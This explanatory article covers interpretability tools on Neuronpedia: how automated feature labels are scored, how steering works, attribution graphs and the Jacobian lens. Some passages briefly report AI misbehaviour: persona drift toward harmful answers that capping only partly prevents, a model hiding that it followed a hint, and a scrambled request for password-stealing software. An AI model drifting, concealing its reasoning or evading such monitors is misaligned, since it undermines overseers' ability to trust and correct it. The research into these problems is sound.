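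A measure called intersection over union penalises both mistakes. It divides the number of pictures that both fit the label and activate the neuron by the number that do at least one. "Pet" scores 1, "dog" scores 0.67 and "animal" scores 0.5.

Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 measures of label accuracy by making correct labels too narrow or too broad. A useful measure should give the altered labels lower scores, and only five passed both tests. Ordinary correlation passed, but it failed when they calculated it on the usual mixture of top examples and random passages.

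Such mixtures make rare features seem common. Suppose a feature is active on one passage in 1,000, but its label fits 20 in 1,000, including that one. In a test with 100 active and 100 inactive passages, the label would fit all the active passages and about two of the inactive ones, for a balanced accuracy of 0.99. But in ordinary text, the feature would be inactive on 19 out of every 20 passages that fit the label.

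### Random models can score well too

A label can be accurate without describing anything the model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random parameters. Llama 3.1 70B then wrote and scored labels for 100 features from each SAE.

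The fuzzing scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model but were further apart in the smallest models. As a control, Heap and colleagues also replaced the numbers representing each token in a trained model with fresh random noise every time the token appeared. Scores then fell almost to chance, so the test doesn't give high scores to everything.

The control also suggests why random models do well. In an ordinary random model, the word "tasks" starts as the same list of numbers each time it appears, and the random layers preserve enough of the difference between words for an SAE to detect. One SAE feature was active on "tasks" and another on "small". Such features are easy to label because they mostly repeat information already in the input.

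Heap and colleagues found that features from random models were usually active on one or a few distinct tokens, while those from trained models were active on a wider range, especially in later layers. The scores did not capture this difference. A high average score therefore does not establish that an SAE has found something the model learned, though Heap and colleagues don't claim that SAEs find nothing extra in trained models.

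### Better labels and fairer tests

An imperfect label can still be a useful starting point for visitors who go on to read the examples. They would probably soon notice if the examples had nothing in common.

People can also use high-scoring labels to predict when a feature will activate. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), a study of medical search, asked five medical experts to predict from a label whether a passage would activate a feature. Their combined answers were right for 27 of 30 passages. The 30 features came from the 60 with the highest scores, so the result may not hold for typical labels.

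Newer methods clearly produce better labels than the default ones. SAEExplainer had the highest success rate in all six layers that He and colleagues tested. It probably had some advantage because its training rewarded labels whose texts activated the feature, though the test used different prompts and new features. The human annotators' results also favour SAEExplainer, but its success rate in the hardest layer was only 26.6%.

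Meng and colleagues' model takes less computation to run on a new SAE because it needs no example texts. Its best version agreed with Neuronpedia's filtered labels on 56% of features sampled from the whole dictionary and 80.5% of those with low index numbers. The same language model without this training agreed on less than 3%. Labels broader or narrower than Neuronpedia's counted as agreement, and Meng and colleagues warn that agreement doesn't prove either label correct.

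Neither method can give a clear meaning to a feature that has none. A platform could run a filter like Meng and colleagues' and tell visitors when the filter finds no consistent pattern. This would often be more useful than another label.

The scores are easier to improve. Chen recommends publishing the best result obtained without the label next to each score, and cutting passages at random positions. Marks in inactive passages should also follow the same pattern as marks in active ones, although Chen has not yet built a test that does this. Swapping labels between features helps check whether a scorer relies on the label, since one that does should then do much worse. On the randomly cut passages, Jev's correlation fell from 0.331 with the real labels to 0.013 with swapped ones, and an open 8-billion-parameter Llama model's fell from 0.194 to 0.019.

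## What happens when a user steers a model in the browser?

When a visitor steers a model on Neuronpedia, the site adds a feature's direction to the model's activations at one layer, and the later layers work from the altered activations. The site repeats this for each token as the model generates text. The model's parameters don't change, so the effect ends when the visitor removes the feature.

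The default method is one addition:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Here $h$ is the activation at the chosen layer, $v$ is the feature's direction (its column in the SAE's decoder matrix), and $\alpha$ is the strength. A positive strength adds the feature, and a negative one removes it. Neuronpedia's *Steering* compares the tool to Golden Gate Claude, a version of Claude that Anthropic put online for a day in May 2024 and that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge.

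This method uses the SAE only for the direction, so anything the SAE fails to capture stays in $h$. *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025), a Google explainer, describes another approach, which is to raise the feature's activation in $z$, decode, and replace the original activation with the reconstruction. That discards whatever the SAE missed, unless the program adds the reconstruction error back, as Goodfire's did.

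With the error added back, the second approach becomes a version of the first. Suppose a program fixes feature $i$ at the value $\alpha$, a method called clamping. Every other feature's contribution stays the same, which leaves

$$h' = h + (\alpha - z_i)\,d_i$$

where $z_i$ is the feature's original activation and $d_i$ is its direction. Clamping therefore adds less where the feature is already active.

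Neuronpedia offers two alternatives to simple addition. One keeps the part of the activation that doesn't lie along the direction and multiplies the part that does by the strength. The other is a cap, which stops the activation from going past a set point along the direction. The toy SAE from the first section had a bridges direction of (1, 0). For a text with the activation (3, 2), a strength of 2 gives three different results:

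| Method | Calculation for the bridges part | New activation |
|---|---|---|
| Simple addition | 3 + 2 | (5, 2) |
| Multiplication | 3 × 2 | (6, 2) |
| Cap | 3, cut to 2 | (2, 2) |

The same number strengthens the concept of bridges under two methods and weakens it under the third, multiplication. Multiplication also has no effect on an activation with no component along the direction, so it can't introduce a concept that isn't already present.

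### An example with its settings

Neuronpedia's documentation has a sample request for programmers, with the same settings as the web page:

- **Prompt:** "The most iconic structure on Earth is"
- **Model:** Gemma-2-2B
- **Feature:** number 3124, from a layer-20 SAE with about 16,000 features
- **Strength:** 38.5, with a multiplier of 4
- **Method:** simple addition
- **Length:** up to 48 tokens
- **Temperature:** 0.5
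- **Seed:** 16

The multiplier applies to every feature in the request, so the effective strength is 38.5 × 4 = 154. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each token, and at 0 it would always choose the most likely one. The seed fixes the random choices so that others can reproduce the output.

The site returns two texts, one from the ordinary model and one from the steered model. The ordinary model would probably name a famous landmark in response to this prompt anyway, so a landmark in the steered text is little evidence of steering until the visitor has seen the ordinary model's text. Random sampling can also make two ordinary answers differ, so the comparison is worth repeating with several seeds.

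Besides steering with SAE features, visitors can upload a direction of their own, such as one computed from pairs of contrasting texts, and the site gives it a dashboard. Neuronpedia's sample is a "dinosaurs" vector for the chat version of Gemma-2-2B, with a default strength of 44. Visitors can also steer features inside an attribution graph.

### Too little and too much

The right strength depends on the size of the activation. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the length of the residual-stream vector grows roughly in line with the layer number, so it is about 15 at layer 15. One SAE for that layer has a feature for the Eiffel Tower, with a highest recorded activation of 4.77. Steering with it on Neuronpedia gave these results:

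| Prompt | Strength 8 | Strength 11 |
|---|---|---|
| "Who are you?" | The model claims to be a large metal structure | Repetitive gibberish |
| "Give me some ideas for starting a business" | No obvious effect | A clear mention of the Eiffel Tower |

No single strength worked for both prompts. In a larger test with 50 prompts, the best strength was about half the typical length of the activation, and only a narrow range around it was useful.

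Weak steering often has no visible effect because the added vector is small compared with the rest of the residual stream. It may shift the token probabilities slightly without changing which token the model outputs.

Strong steering makes the activation's original content relatively smaller. For example, if an activation has length 15, adding a perpendicular steering vector of length 8 makes the total length $\sqrt{15^2+8^2}=17$. Later layers rescale their input, so the original content keeps 15/17, or 88%, of its relative size. A steering vector of length 30 would leave it with only 45%. Steering also adds the same vector at every token, so the tokens' activations become more alike, and later layers receive inputs unlike anything in training. At high strengths, the Eiffel Tower model wrote little except "E E E E E".

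Advice about steering strength for one model may not work on another. Anthropic reported steering Claude at five to ten times a feature's highest recorded activation. That range would be about 25 to 50 for the Eiffel Tower feature, but almost any strength above 20 produced gibberish.

### What a striking result is evidence for

If the steered model keeps writing about bridges across several prompts and seeds and the default model doesn't, that is good evidence that the direction affects the output.

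Steered text is weak evidence that a feature's label is right, because most labels describe what activates the feature, whereas steering shows what the feature promotes. One feature activates strongly on the word "primary", but steering hard with it makes the model repeat "school", as if continuing the phrase "primary school". Someone who saw only the steered text would label the feature differently from someone who saw only examples of text that activates it.

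Several labels can also fit the same output. If a steered model keeps mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge, the feature could represent that bridge, San Francisco or tourist attractions in general. To tell these apart, a visitor would need to test the feature on texts about other bridges and other sights in the city.

Steering also does not establish how the model normally uses the feature. The strength of 8 that produced the "large metal structure" is well above 4.77, the feature's highest activation on any text in the dataset. Steering applies the feature even to tokens where it would ordinarily be inactive. To learn about ordinary use, a researcher can switch the feature off in texts where it is naturally active and measure what changes, as Liu and Deng did in the tests described earlier. A researcher can also add a random direction of the same length as a control, because any large enough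 change to the activations will disturb the output.

### AxBench and the reply

AxBench, a benchmark that Wu and colleagues published in 2025, compared steering with simpler ways of getting a model to bring up a concept. The steered model answers ordinary instructions, and GPT-4o mini rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept ($c$), following the instruction ($i$) and fluency ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

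$$S=\frac{3}{\frac{1}{c}+\frac{1}{i}+\frac{1}{f}}$$

A zero on any rating makes the overall score zero. An answer that includes the concept awkwardly ($c=1$) but is otherwise perfect scores 1.5, and the lowest nonzero score is 1.

On Gemma 2 models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, SAE steering scored about 0.2 on average, while prompting, which tells the model to include the concept, scored about 0.9. Since every non-zero score is at least 1, at most about a fifth of the SAE-steered answers scored above zero.

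Developers train chat models to follow instructions, which gives prompting an advantage. AxBench also took its SAE features and their labels from Neuronpedia, so a feature with a wrong label scores lower for failing to produce a concept it never represented. The previous section described how common wrong labels are.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that AxBench was unfair to SAEs for this sort of reason. They labelled features of Gemma-2-9B-IT without a language model, using the topic tags that users had given to posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums, on subjects from cooking to law. For instance, a feature matched the tag "baseball" if it was active on a large enough share of the tokens in posts with that tag and seldom active in other posts.

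They then dropped tags with too few posts and features that did little to raise the probability of their own top tokens, and kept the 50 best matches. They also chose a separate steering strength for each feature, whereas AxBench had used one value for all.

With these changes, features from several forums scored about as well as AxBench had reported for LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small set of extra weights. Prompting still did better. When Jørgensen and Hansen tested 100 random features with their Neuronpedia labels, the scores were about as low as AxBench had reported.

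The claim in their full title that SAEs "can outperform simple baselines" is true of some baselines but not of prompting, the simplest one. The comparison with LoRA is also rough, because AxBench measured LoRA on different concepts. Simple tags such as "baseball" may be easier to work into an answer than Neuronpedia's long labels, and prompting scores rose with the new labels too. Jørgensen and Hansen reply that easier labels can't explain all of the improvement in steering, since it nearly caught up with prompting on the concept rating alone. They also found that the features they had selected steered better than random ones even when both kept their Neuronpedia labels.

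The two papers are compatible because AxBench measured how well a typical labelled feature steers, while Jørgensen and Hansen tested carefully chosen ones. A visitor who searches for a label and tries the first result is closer to the situation AxBench measured. Trying several features and adjusting the strength of each should help.

Other tests also favour prompting. At the best steering strength, the Eiffel Tower feature scored 0.44 on AxBench's scale, while a plain instruction to mention the tower scored 1.67. *Mind the Coherence Gap* tested an automatic steering tool from Goodfire, whose public demo and API have since closed. The test covered two Llama models, with 10 goals and 30 prompts for each. Prompting was about the best method overall. Steering alone reduced the answers' coherence by about 0.6 points and still produced less of the intended behaviour.

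Jørgensen and Hansen themselves call feature steering "controlled damage" and consider it less useful in products than in research. They argue that successful steering can confirm a feature's true label, because a label based on examples may only reflect the dataset. That is reasonable for labels that describe a feature's effect on the output, but as the "primary" feature shows, such a label may be a poor guide to when the feature is active.

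### The Assistant Axis

Steering can also keep a model within its usual behaviour. Neuronpedia's Assistant Axis demo, released in January 2026, applies a cap to Llama 3.3 70B.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open-weight models play a wide range of characters and recorded the average activations for each. They then subtracted the characters' average from the average when the models answered in their default role as an AI assistant. They call the resulting direction the Assistant Axis. A model's position along it measures how closely the model is keeping to that role.

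Ordinary tasks such as coding kept the models near the assistant end. Conversations in which users were emotionally vulnerable or pressed a model to reflect on its own workings tended to move it away. Lu and colleagues call this movement "persona drift" and found that it predicted harmful or bizarre answers. Their remedy, activation capping, changes an activation only when it drifts outside a normal range along the axis, moving it back to the edge of that range. They found that this reduced harmful answers without making the models less capable.

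Visitors to the demo can chat with the default and capped versions of the model side by side and, according to Anthropic's *Assistant Axis*, view the activations along the axis. The demo page, *Assistant Axis* (Lu, 2026), offers three prepared conversations, about isolation, sycophancy and tax fraud, and a free chat. The free chat is the better test because prepared examples are likely to show the method at its best. In *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight*, Chanin, Hanna and colleagues (2026) invited visitors to try to break the capped model and said that it is "not unbreakable".

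The normal range also depends on the language. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) found that limits set on English conversations do not transfer to other languages. If a model's ordinary activations in another language lie outside the English range, the cap will alter them even when the model hasn't drifted.

### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, which Neuronpedia added in July 2026, lists words for the concepts a model is representing at each token, including words that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. Neuronpedia demonstrates it by asking a Qwen model how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The model answers correctly without writing out any reasoning, and the lens's top entry is "spiders".

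The method comes from Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026). It measures how a small change to the residual stream at one layer would affect the final layer, at that token and at later ones. A table of such effects is called a Jacobian. Its values depend on the text, so the method averages them over many tokens and 1,000 texts:

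$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad t'\ge t$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$ at token $t$, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the residual stream after the last layer at token $t'$, which is either the same token or a later one. To read an activation, the lens multiplies it by $J_\ell$ and then scores every word in the vocabulary as the model itself would:

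$$\text{lens}(h_\ell)=\text{softmax}\left(W_U^{\top}\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\right)$$

The function $\text{norm}$ is the model's usual rescaling, $W_U$ is its unembedding matrix, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The top words are those the activation would, on average, make the model more likely to write now or later.

The logits on a feature dashboard come from a cruder calculation that skips the later layers. The logit lens, an older method, does the same with whole activations. The Jacobian lens estimates what the later layers do. It also includes future tokens, so it can pick up "spiders" even though the next word is "eight".

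Visitors can also swap two concepts. Each word in the vocabulary has its own direction at each layer. The program measures how much of the activation lies along each of the two words' directions, exchanges the amounts, and leaves the rest unchanged. For example, if the question is how many legs a spider has, swapping "spider" for "ant" would test whether the answer changes from eight to six. Such a change would be better evidence about the model's reasoning than making it talk about ants, because neither animal appears in the answer.

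A simpler possible explanation is that the directions for "spider" and "eight" overlap, so a swap changes the answer directly. The original experiments included a test for this overlap. In the middle layers, swapping the intermediate concept changed the output more than swapping the answer did. Outside researchers reproduced several of the main findings on Qwen3.6-27B, but on some prompts the two kinds of swap were about equally effective.

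Neuronpedia's team warns that swaps are easy to overdo in smaller models, where it had to apply them to fewer layers to get the intended result. Swapping at many layers repeats the intervention at each one, so it can fail for the same reason as setting the strength too high.

Gurnee and colleagues found that the lens also produces noisy, mostly uninterpretable output in roughly the first third of the layers. In its basic form, the lens can list only concepts that correspond to a single token, so it misses many that need a phrase.

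One independent test on GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium found no advantage for the Jacobian lens over the logit lens. It used 60 prompts and checked how highly each lens ranked the token the model would choose next. The Jacobian lens did worse at all 11 layers tested in the small model and at 22 of 23 in the medium model, where the remaining layer was practically a tie. Fitting the Jacobian lens on 150 texts instead of 30 made little difference.

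This result is a fair reason for caution about using the lens on GPT-2, but it is weaker evidence about larger models. The logit lens is best at predicting the next token, and earlier work had found that it performs unusually well on GPT-2. The test also didn't look for intermediate concepts such as "spiders". It is harder to dismiss the finding that the Jacobian lens was also worse at predicting tokens up to five places ahead, which should have suited it. The small number of texts probably doesn't explain the poor performance, because the Qwen3.6-27B researchers used only 25.

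Even where the lens works, it may not be a good detector. A separate test used Neuronpedia's lens for Qwen2.5-7B to identify answers in which the model had followed a hint without saying so. The lens scored 0.746 and a method based on word frequencies scored 0.690, a smaller difference than the margin the tester had set in advance. For now, the lens is more useful for suggesting what a model might be computing than for confirming it.

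By July, Neuronpedia had ready-made lenses for 36 models, the largest being Llama 70B. In October it announced an improved version called the J++ Lens.

### What runs behind the page

Neuronpedia runs new steering requests live and saves the results. According to its privacy policy, other people can't browse the results unless the user shares a link, which opens the saved text.

A shared link records one run. To check whether the result is typical, readers need to repeat the run with other seeds and prompts.

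Fast software for running language models usually doesn't let anyone read or change activations while the model runs, and research software that does is often slow. In January 2026, Neuronpedia was using the research library nnsight for several models, including Llama 3.3 70B. By the end of August, it had moved all its live tools to its own program, interp-engine, which adds this ability to vLLM, a fast and widely used program for running models.

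Lin reports that on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, interp-engine processes over 40 times as much text in a given time as Transformers, a standard library for running open models. In a demonstration with the Jacobian lens on the same model, it finished about seven times faster and gave the same output. A single visitor would probably notice a speedup closer to sevenfold, while the larger figure matters more for a site serving many people at once.

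Other developers have built similar tools. The one described in *vLLM-Lens* ran three lie-detection tests on 371 conversations in under four and a half minutes with Kimi-K2.5, a trillion-parameter model, but it works only on the residual stream. interp-engine can read and change activations at 34 kinds of places in a model. Neuronpedia needs this range because some of its tools use attention heads and MLPs.

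A mistake in interp-engine, such as misidentifying where a layer's output begins, could shift every activation on the site without producing an error message, and the steered text might still look plausible. To catch such mistakes, Lin's team compared the program's outputs for more than 50 models with those of Transformers and other interpretability programs. Some of the disagreements came from bugs in the other programs, and the team helped fix several of them. The comparison can't rule out a mistake that all the programs share. Lin has published the scripts so that other people can repeat the checks.

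## How does an attribution-graph viewer work?

An attribution-graph viewer traces a predicted word back through the features that led to it. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Circuit Tracing*, an Anthropic paper. The method replaces parts of the model with simpler ones, and most of the graphs' weaknesses come from that replacement.

### From a prompt to a graph

Effects are hard to trace through an ordinary model because its MLPs are nonlinear. Doubling one input to an MLP might more than double the output or leave it unchanged, depending on the other inputs. The method gets around this for one prompt at a time:

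1. The program runs the prompt through the model and records the activations.
2. It replaces each MLP with a transcoder, which predicts the MLP's output from a few active features.
3. At every layer and token, it adds back the difference between the MLP's real output and the transcoder's prediction. These differences become the graph's error nodes.
4. It fixes the attention patterns (the weights that set how much each token draws on earlier ones) at their values from the original run. It also fixes the factors that rescale the residual stream.

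Ameisen and colleagues call the result a local replacement model. On this prompt, it produces exactly the same output as the original model because the error nodes add back whatever the transcoders miss, so the match is not evidence that the transcoders work the way the MLPs do.

The graph has nodes for the active features, the prompt's tokens, the errors and the likely next tokens. Neuronpedia uses *circuit-tracer*, an open-source program by Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025). By default, the program includes just enough of the most likely next tokens to account for 95% of the probability, up to a maximum of ten.

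Each edge measures the direct effect of a source node $s$ on a target node $t$:

$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the source feature's activation. The weight $w_{s\to t}$ measures how closely the source's direction matches the target's encoder pattern across every route through the residual stream and the fixed attention heads. The edges into a feature, plus any constant offset, add up to its value before the transcoder removes weak matches.

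Suppose a "Texas" feature is active on the word "Dallas" and has four inputs (the numbers are invented):

| Source | $a_s$ | $w_{s\to t}$ | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Dallas" feature | 5 | 0.6 | 3.0 |
| "State" feature | 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| "Foreign cities" feature | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Error node | | | 0.5 |
| **Total** | | | **4.0** |

If the "Dallas" feature's activation fell from 5 to 3, its edge would shrink to 1.8 and the total to 2.8. The real model might respond differently, because the change could also alter its attention patterns.

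Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the program prunes the graph. It ignores the signs of the edges and rescales them so that each node's inputs add up to 1. In the example, the shares are 60%, 20%, 10% and 10%. It then multiplies the shares along every path to the output and adds the paths together:

$$B=R+R^2+R^3+\cdots=(I-R)^{-1}-I$$

$R$ is the matrix of shares, $R^2$ covers paths of two steps, and $I$ is the identity matrix. If the "Dallas" feature supplies 60% of the input to the "Texas" feature, which supplies 50% of the input to a "say Austin" feature, which supplies 40% of the input to the output "Austin", then the influence of "Dallas" along this path is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.12. Because the calculation ignores signs, a node that works against the answer can rank as highly as one that supports it.

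The program ranks nodes by influence and keeps the top ones that together account for a chosen share of the total influence. Ameisen and colleagues give figures for one prompt about an acronym. "Completeness" is the share of the nodes' inputs that doesn't come from errors, weighted by each node's influence. Removed nodes count as errors.

| Share of influence kept | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
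| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

A graph with 27 nodes is much easier to read than one with 236, but it leaves 42% of the nodes' inputs unexplained.

Calculating an attribution graph is quick. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) used circuit-tracer on Alibaba's Qwen3 models and traced only the 7,500 most influential features. This took seconds for the 0.6-billion-parameter model and a minute or two for the 14-billion-parameter model.

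### Reading the Dallas graph

Given the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is", Gemma-2-2B predicts "Austin". It might reach this answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. It might also have learned a direct association between the two cities.

The viewer's main panel shows the graph, with the prompt's tokens along the bottom and the likely next tokens at the top. Clicking on the next token "Austin" lists the nodes that contribute most to it. Hovering over a feature shows its label, and clicking on it opens its top-activating examples and logits. A visitor can trace contributions from node to node, back to the word "Dallas" in the prompt.

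Hanna and colleagues' saved graph of this prompt includes the layer-21 feature that Neuronpedia labelled "cities" with its newer method. According to Lin, Neuronpedia ran that method on the transcoder features in layers 16 to 25 to produce the labels shown in graphs.

Visitors can pin the important nodes to a separate panel and combine similar ones into a "supernode". Hanna and colleagues sorted 19 features into five:

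| Supernode | Features | Active on |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 5 | "capital" |
| State | 2 | "state" |
| Texas | 6 | "Dallas" |
| Preposition followed by place name | 2 | "is" |
| Capital cities / say a capital city | 4 | "is" |

The graph supports the two-step explanation, because features for Texas are active on "Dallas" even though the prompt never mentions Texas. However, a joint review that Neuronpedia published in August 2025 found that Gemma-2-2B's graph for a similar prompt also had "shortcut" paths straight from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to use both routes.

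People choose which features to group into a supernode. One of the six Texas features is also active on "is", where Hanna and colleagues pinned it separately and left it out of the group. Ameisen and colleagues group features that share a property relevant to the prompt. For an acronym, they combined three features for the word "digital" because only its first letter mattered. They even put a feature that is more active on the word "synergy" in a "Michael Jordan" group.

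Some grouping is necessary because transcoders split concepts finely. Ameisen and colleagues found 12 prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", but no single feature was active on all of them. They tried to automate the grouping, but no method covered every case they needed. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a clustering method that reduces the work and produces supernodes that Neuronpedia can display.

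Labels are another source of mistakes, even when people write them. Ameisen and colleagues studied how Haiku adds two numbers, a task simple enough that they could check each feature on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They found that one feature was active when one number ended in 6 and the other in 9. Before checking, they had taken it to mean "the sum ends in 5", because a 5 usually came next in the examples.

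### Testing the explanation

A researcher can test a hypothesis drawn from a graph by changing features in the original model. Hanna and colleagues made a second graph, with Oakland in place of Dallas, and found features for California. They then returned to the Dallas prompt and, only in layers 16 to 21, multiplied the Texas features' activations by −4 and set the California features to ten times their original values.

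The probabilities they report are for a slightly different wording, "Fact: The state containing Dallas has its capital in":

| Next token | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Austin | 0.441 | 0.087 |
| Sacramento | Not in the top five | 0.303 |

This is good evidence that the features help determine which state's capital the model names, because an arbitrary disturbance would be unlikely to produce the capital of California. As with strong steering in general, though, it does not show how much the model normally relies on these features. Ameisen and colleagues also often had to push features well past zero to change an output, and they suspect that the features they changed capture only part of the mechanism.

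Some predictions are also too easy to confirm. Ameisen and colleagues note that, with the attention patterns fixed, an experiment is "nearly forced" to confirm a direct link between two features, because the edge already measures that link. Checking whether the effects further along match the graph is a better test. The change in output from Austin to Sacramento is more convincing because the output is several steps from the Texas features.

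Hanna and colleagues also tested a Spanish prompt, "Hecho: Michael Jordan juega al" ("Fact: Michael Jordan plays"). The graph had separate features for basketball and for Spanish. The model normally continued with "baloncesto en la NBA". When they set the Spanish features to −2 times their original values, it continued with "basket for the Boston Celtics", so the language changed but the text was still about basketball.

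### One prompt at a time

The joint review compares attribution graphs to "execution traces", records of a single run of a program. A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not directly how it does addition in general.

In Haiku's graph for 36 + 59, one set of paths estimates the size of the answer, and another computes its last digit, 5. Together they give 95. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final 6 in 36, Haiku answered 98, which is roughly the right size but has the wrong last digit.

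Other researchers looked at many sums together and found evidence that models represent numbers along a helix and add them using a kind of trigonometry. The graphs show something more like a lookup table, with features for particular combinations of digits. According to the joint review, transcoders may "shatter" such geometric structures because they are trained to preserve information but not its shape.

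Graphs also leave out inactive features, which can be crucial to an explanation. Haiku has "can't answer" features that become inactive when it recognises a name, so they don't appear in the graph for a question about Michael Jordan. To explain why Haiku answers that question, Ameisen and colleagues had to compare the prompt with one about an invented person, Michael Batkin.

### Making and sharing graphs

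Anthropic released circuit-tracer on May 29, 2025. Hanna and Piotrowski wrote it as members of the Anthropic Fellows research programme, and Decode Research, the organisation behind Neuronpedia, built it into the site. At first, visitors could generate graphs only for Gemma-2-2B. Lin reported that visitors had made almost 5,000 graphs by June 13, and the joint review put the total at over 7,000 in August.

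Neuronpedia also displays graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku from Anthropic's research. Visitors can explore these but can't make new ones, because Haiku is not an open-weight model.

Researchers can upload graphs made with other programs or models. Early examples included Goodfire's graph of GPT-2 Small and EleutherAI's graph of a small model called Gelu-4L. The files must follow a format that Neuronpedia based on Anthropic's, and a validator on the site lists any errors or missing fields. The validator checks only the format, so a misleading graph can pass. Every graph has its own link, which can store the visitor's pinned nodes and supernodes.

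Researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind took part in the joint review. EleutherAI and Goodfire had written their own versions of the method, and the groups reproduced many of Anthropic's findings. Their results on small models were often less interesting than the earlier results on Haiku.

In January 2026, Chanin and colleagues announced that circuit-tracer could work with any model in the Transformers library once a user wrote a short file identifying the model's parts. Neuronpedia used this version to add Gemma 3.

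The user still needs transcoders for every MLP in the model, and training them can take a lot of compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that training one set for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model would take about 210 hours on an H100, a high-end GPU. A larger set for the 9-billion-parameter model would take about 3,844 hours.

### Adding attention

Fixing the attention patterns makes the calculation possible, but it can hide the most interesting part of the model's work. Ameisen and colleagues give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". Haiku predicts "Sally", and the graph traces this to the earlier "Sally". The model probably attended to that word because it followed "Aunt", but the graph does not show this.

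The same problem affects multiple-choice questions. Haiku correctly chose option B, 1945, when asked what year the Second World War ended. The graph traced the answer to a feature active on the correct option, but didn't show how the model had selected that option. Ameisen and colleagues found many cases where this limitation made a graph "essentially useless".

The OpenMOSS graphs that Neuronpedia added in April 2026 address this by replacing the attention layers as well as the MLPs. The attention replacement, low-rank sparse attention (Lorsa), has thousands of small heads, only a few of which are active at a time. Each head writes along a single direction, much as a transcoder feature does. OpenMOSS's *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) reports that Lorsa heads scored as well as SAE features on automated interpretability tests.

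The new graphs show transcoder features as circles and attention units as triangles. According to Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, when a visitor selects a triangle, the site lists the features that made the unit attend from one token to another. Each entry is either a single feature or a pair with one feature at each token. Pairs matter because a model calculates attention by comparing two tokens, so neither token's features alone fully explain the result. In the "Aunt Sally" example, a useful pair would link the current "Aunt" with information at "Sally" about the word before it.

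When they were released, these graphs were available only for Qwen3-1.7B. They explain more of the computation than the older graphs, but they depend on a second set of approximations.

### How much the errors hide

Error nodes have no inputs, so a path traced back to one stops there. Completeness measures the share of each node's input that doesn't come from errors. The replacement score is stricter because it measures the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt. If errors supplied 10% of every node's input, completeness would be 0.90, but only 0.9³, or about 73%, of the influence along three-step paths would trace back to the prompt.

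The scores depend on the type of transcoder. A per-layer transcoder imitates the MLP in one layer, and Neuronpedia's first graphs used this type. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Ameisen and colleagues report these scores for a representative graph from an 18-layer research model:

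| Transcoder | Completeness | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

With per-layer transcoders, 63% of the influence on the output came from error nodes. Cross-layer transcoders also generally did better in the joint review's tests on GPT-2, but the difference was smaller and not dramatic.

Errors are a particular problem for unusual text. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku for password-stealing software in a prompt with scrambled spelling and capitalization, and Haiku refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show what had led to the refusal. Safety researchers are often interested in this kind of prompt.

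### Does the replacement work like the original?

A graph with few errors could still be wrong about how the model reaches its answer. Ameisen and colleagues tested this in several ways:

- **Removing the corrections.** They ran the 18-layer model with cross-layer transcoders in place of its MLPs, without error terms or fixed attention. It predicted the same next token as the original on about 50% of test prompts. They had left out prompts where the original was wrong or was at least 80% confident.
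- **Switching off features.** On 20 prompts, they compared the graph's estimate of one feature's influence on another with the effect of switching off the first. The rank correlation was 0.72.
- **Changing activations in both models.** They made the same change in the original and in the local replacement model. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The differences grew considerably over later layers.

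Based on these results, graphs are a reasonable guide to effects over a few layers but a much poorer guide to long chains. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge this, but their tests of specific explanations usually succeeded. Those tests were coarser, though, because they changed whole groups of features and chose the layers where the effect was largest.

Cross-layer transcoders can also misrepresent the steps a model takes to reach its output. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, used a toy model with a known mechanism. The transcoder gave the right outputs but represented a process with several steps as a set of separate one-step links. A similar mistake in the Dallas graph would replace the path through Texas with a direct link from Dallas to Austin.

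Ameisen and colleagues had seen a possible case of this in their own work. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph had a path through seven steps of Copenhagen features, while the cross-layer graph collapsed them into features in layer 1. The cross-layer graph also did not show that features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforced each other. Ameisen and colleagues accepted this risk because shorter paths are easier to read, and because a long path breaks if the transcoder misses one step. Where both types of transcoder are available, comparing their graphs is a sensible check on claims about intermediate steps.

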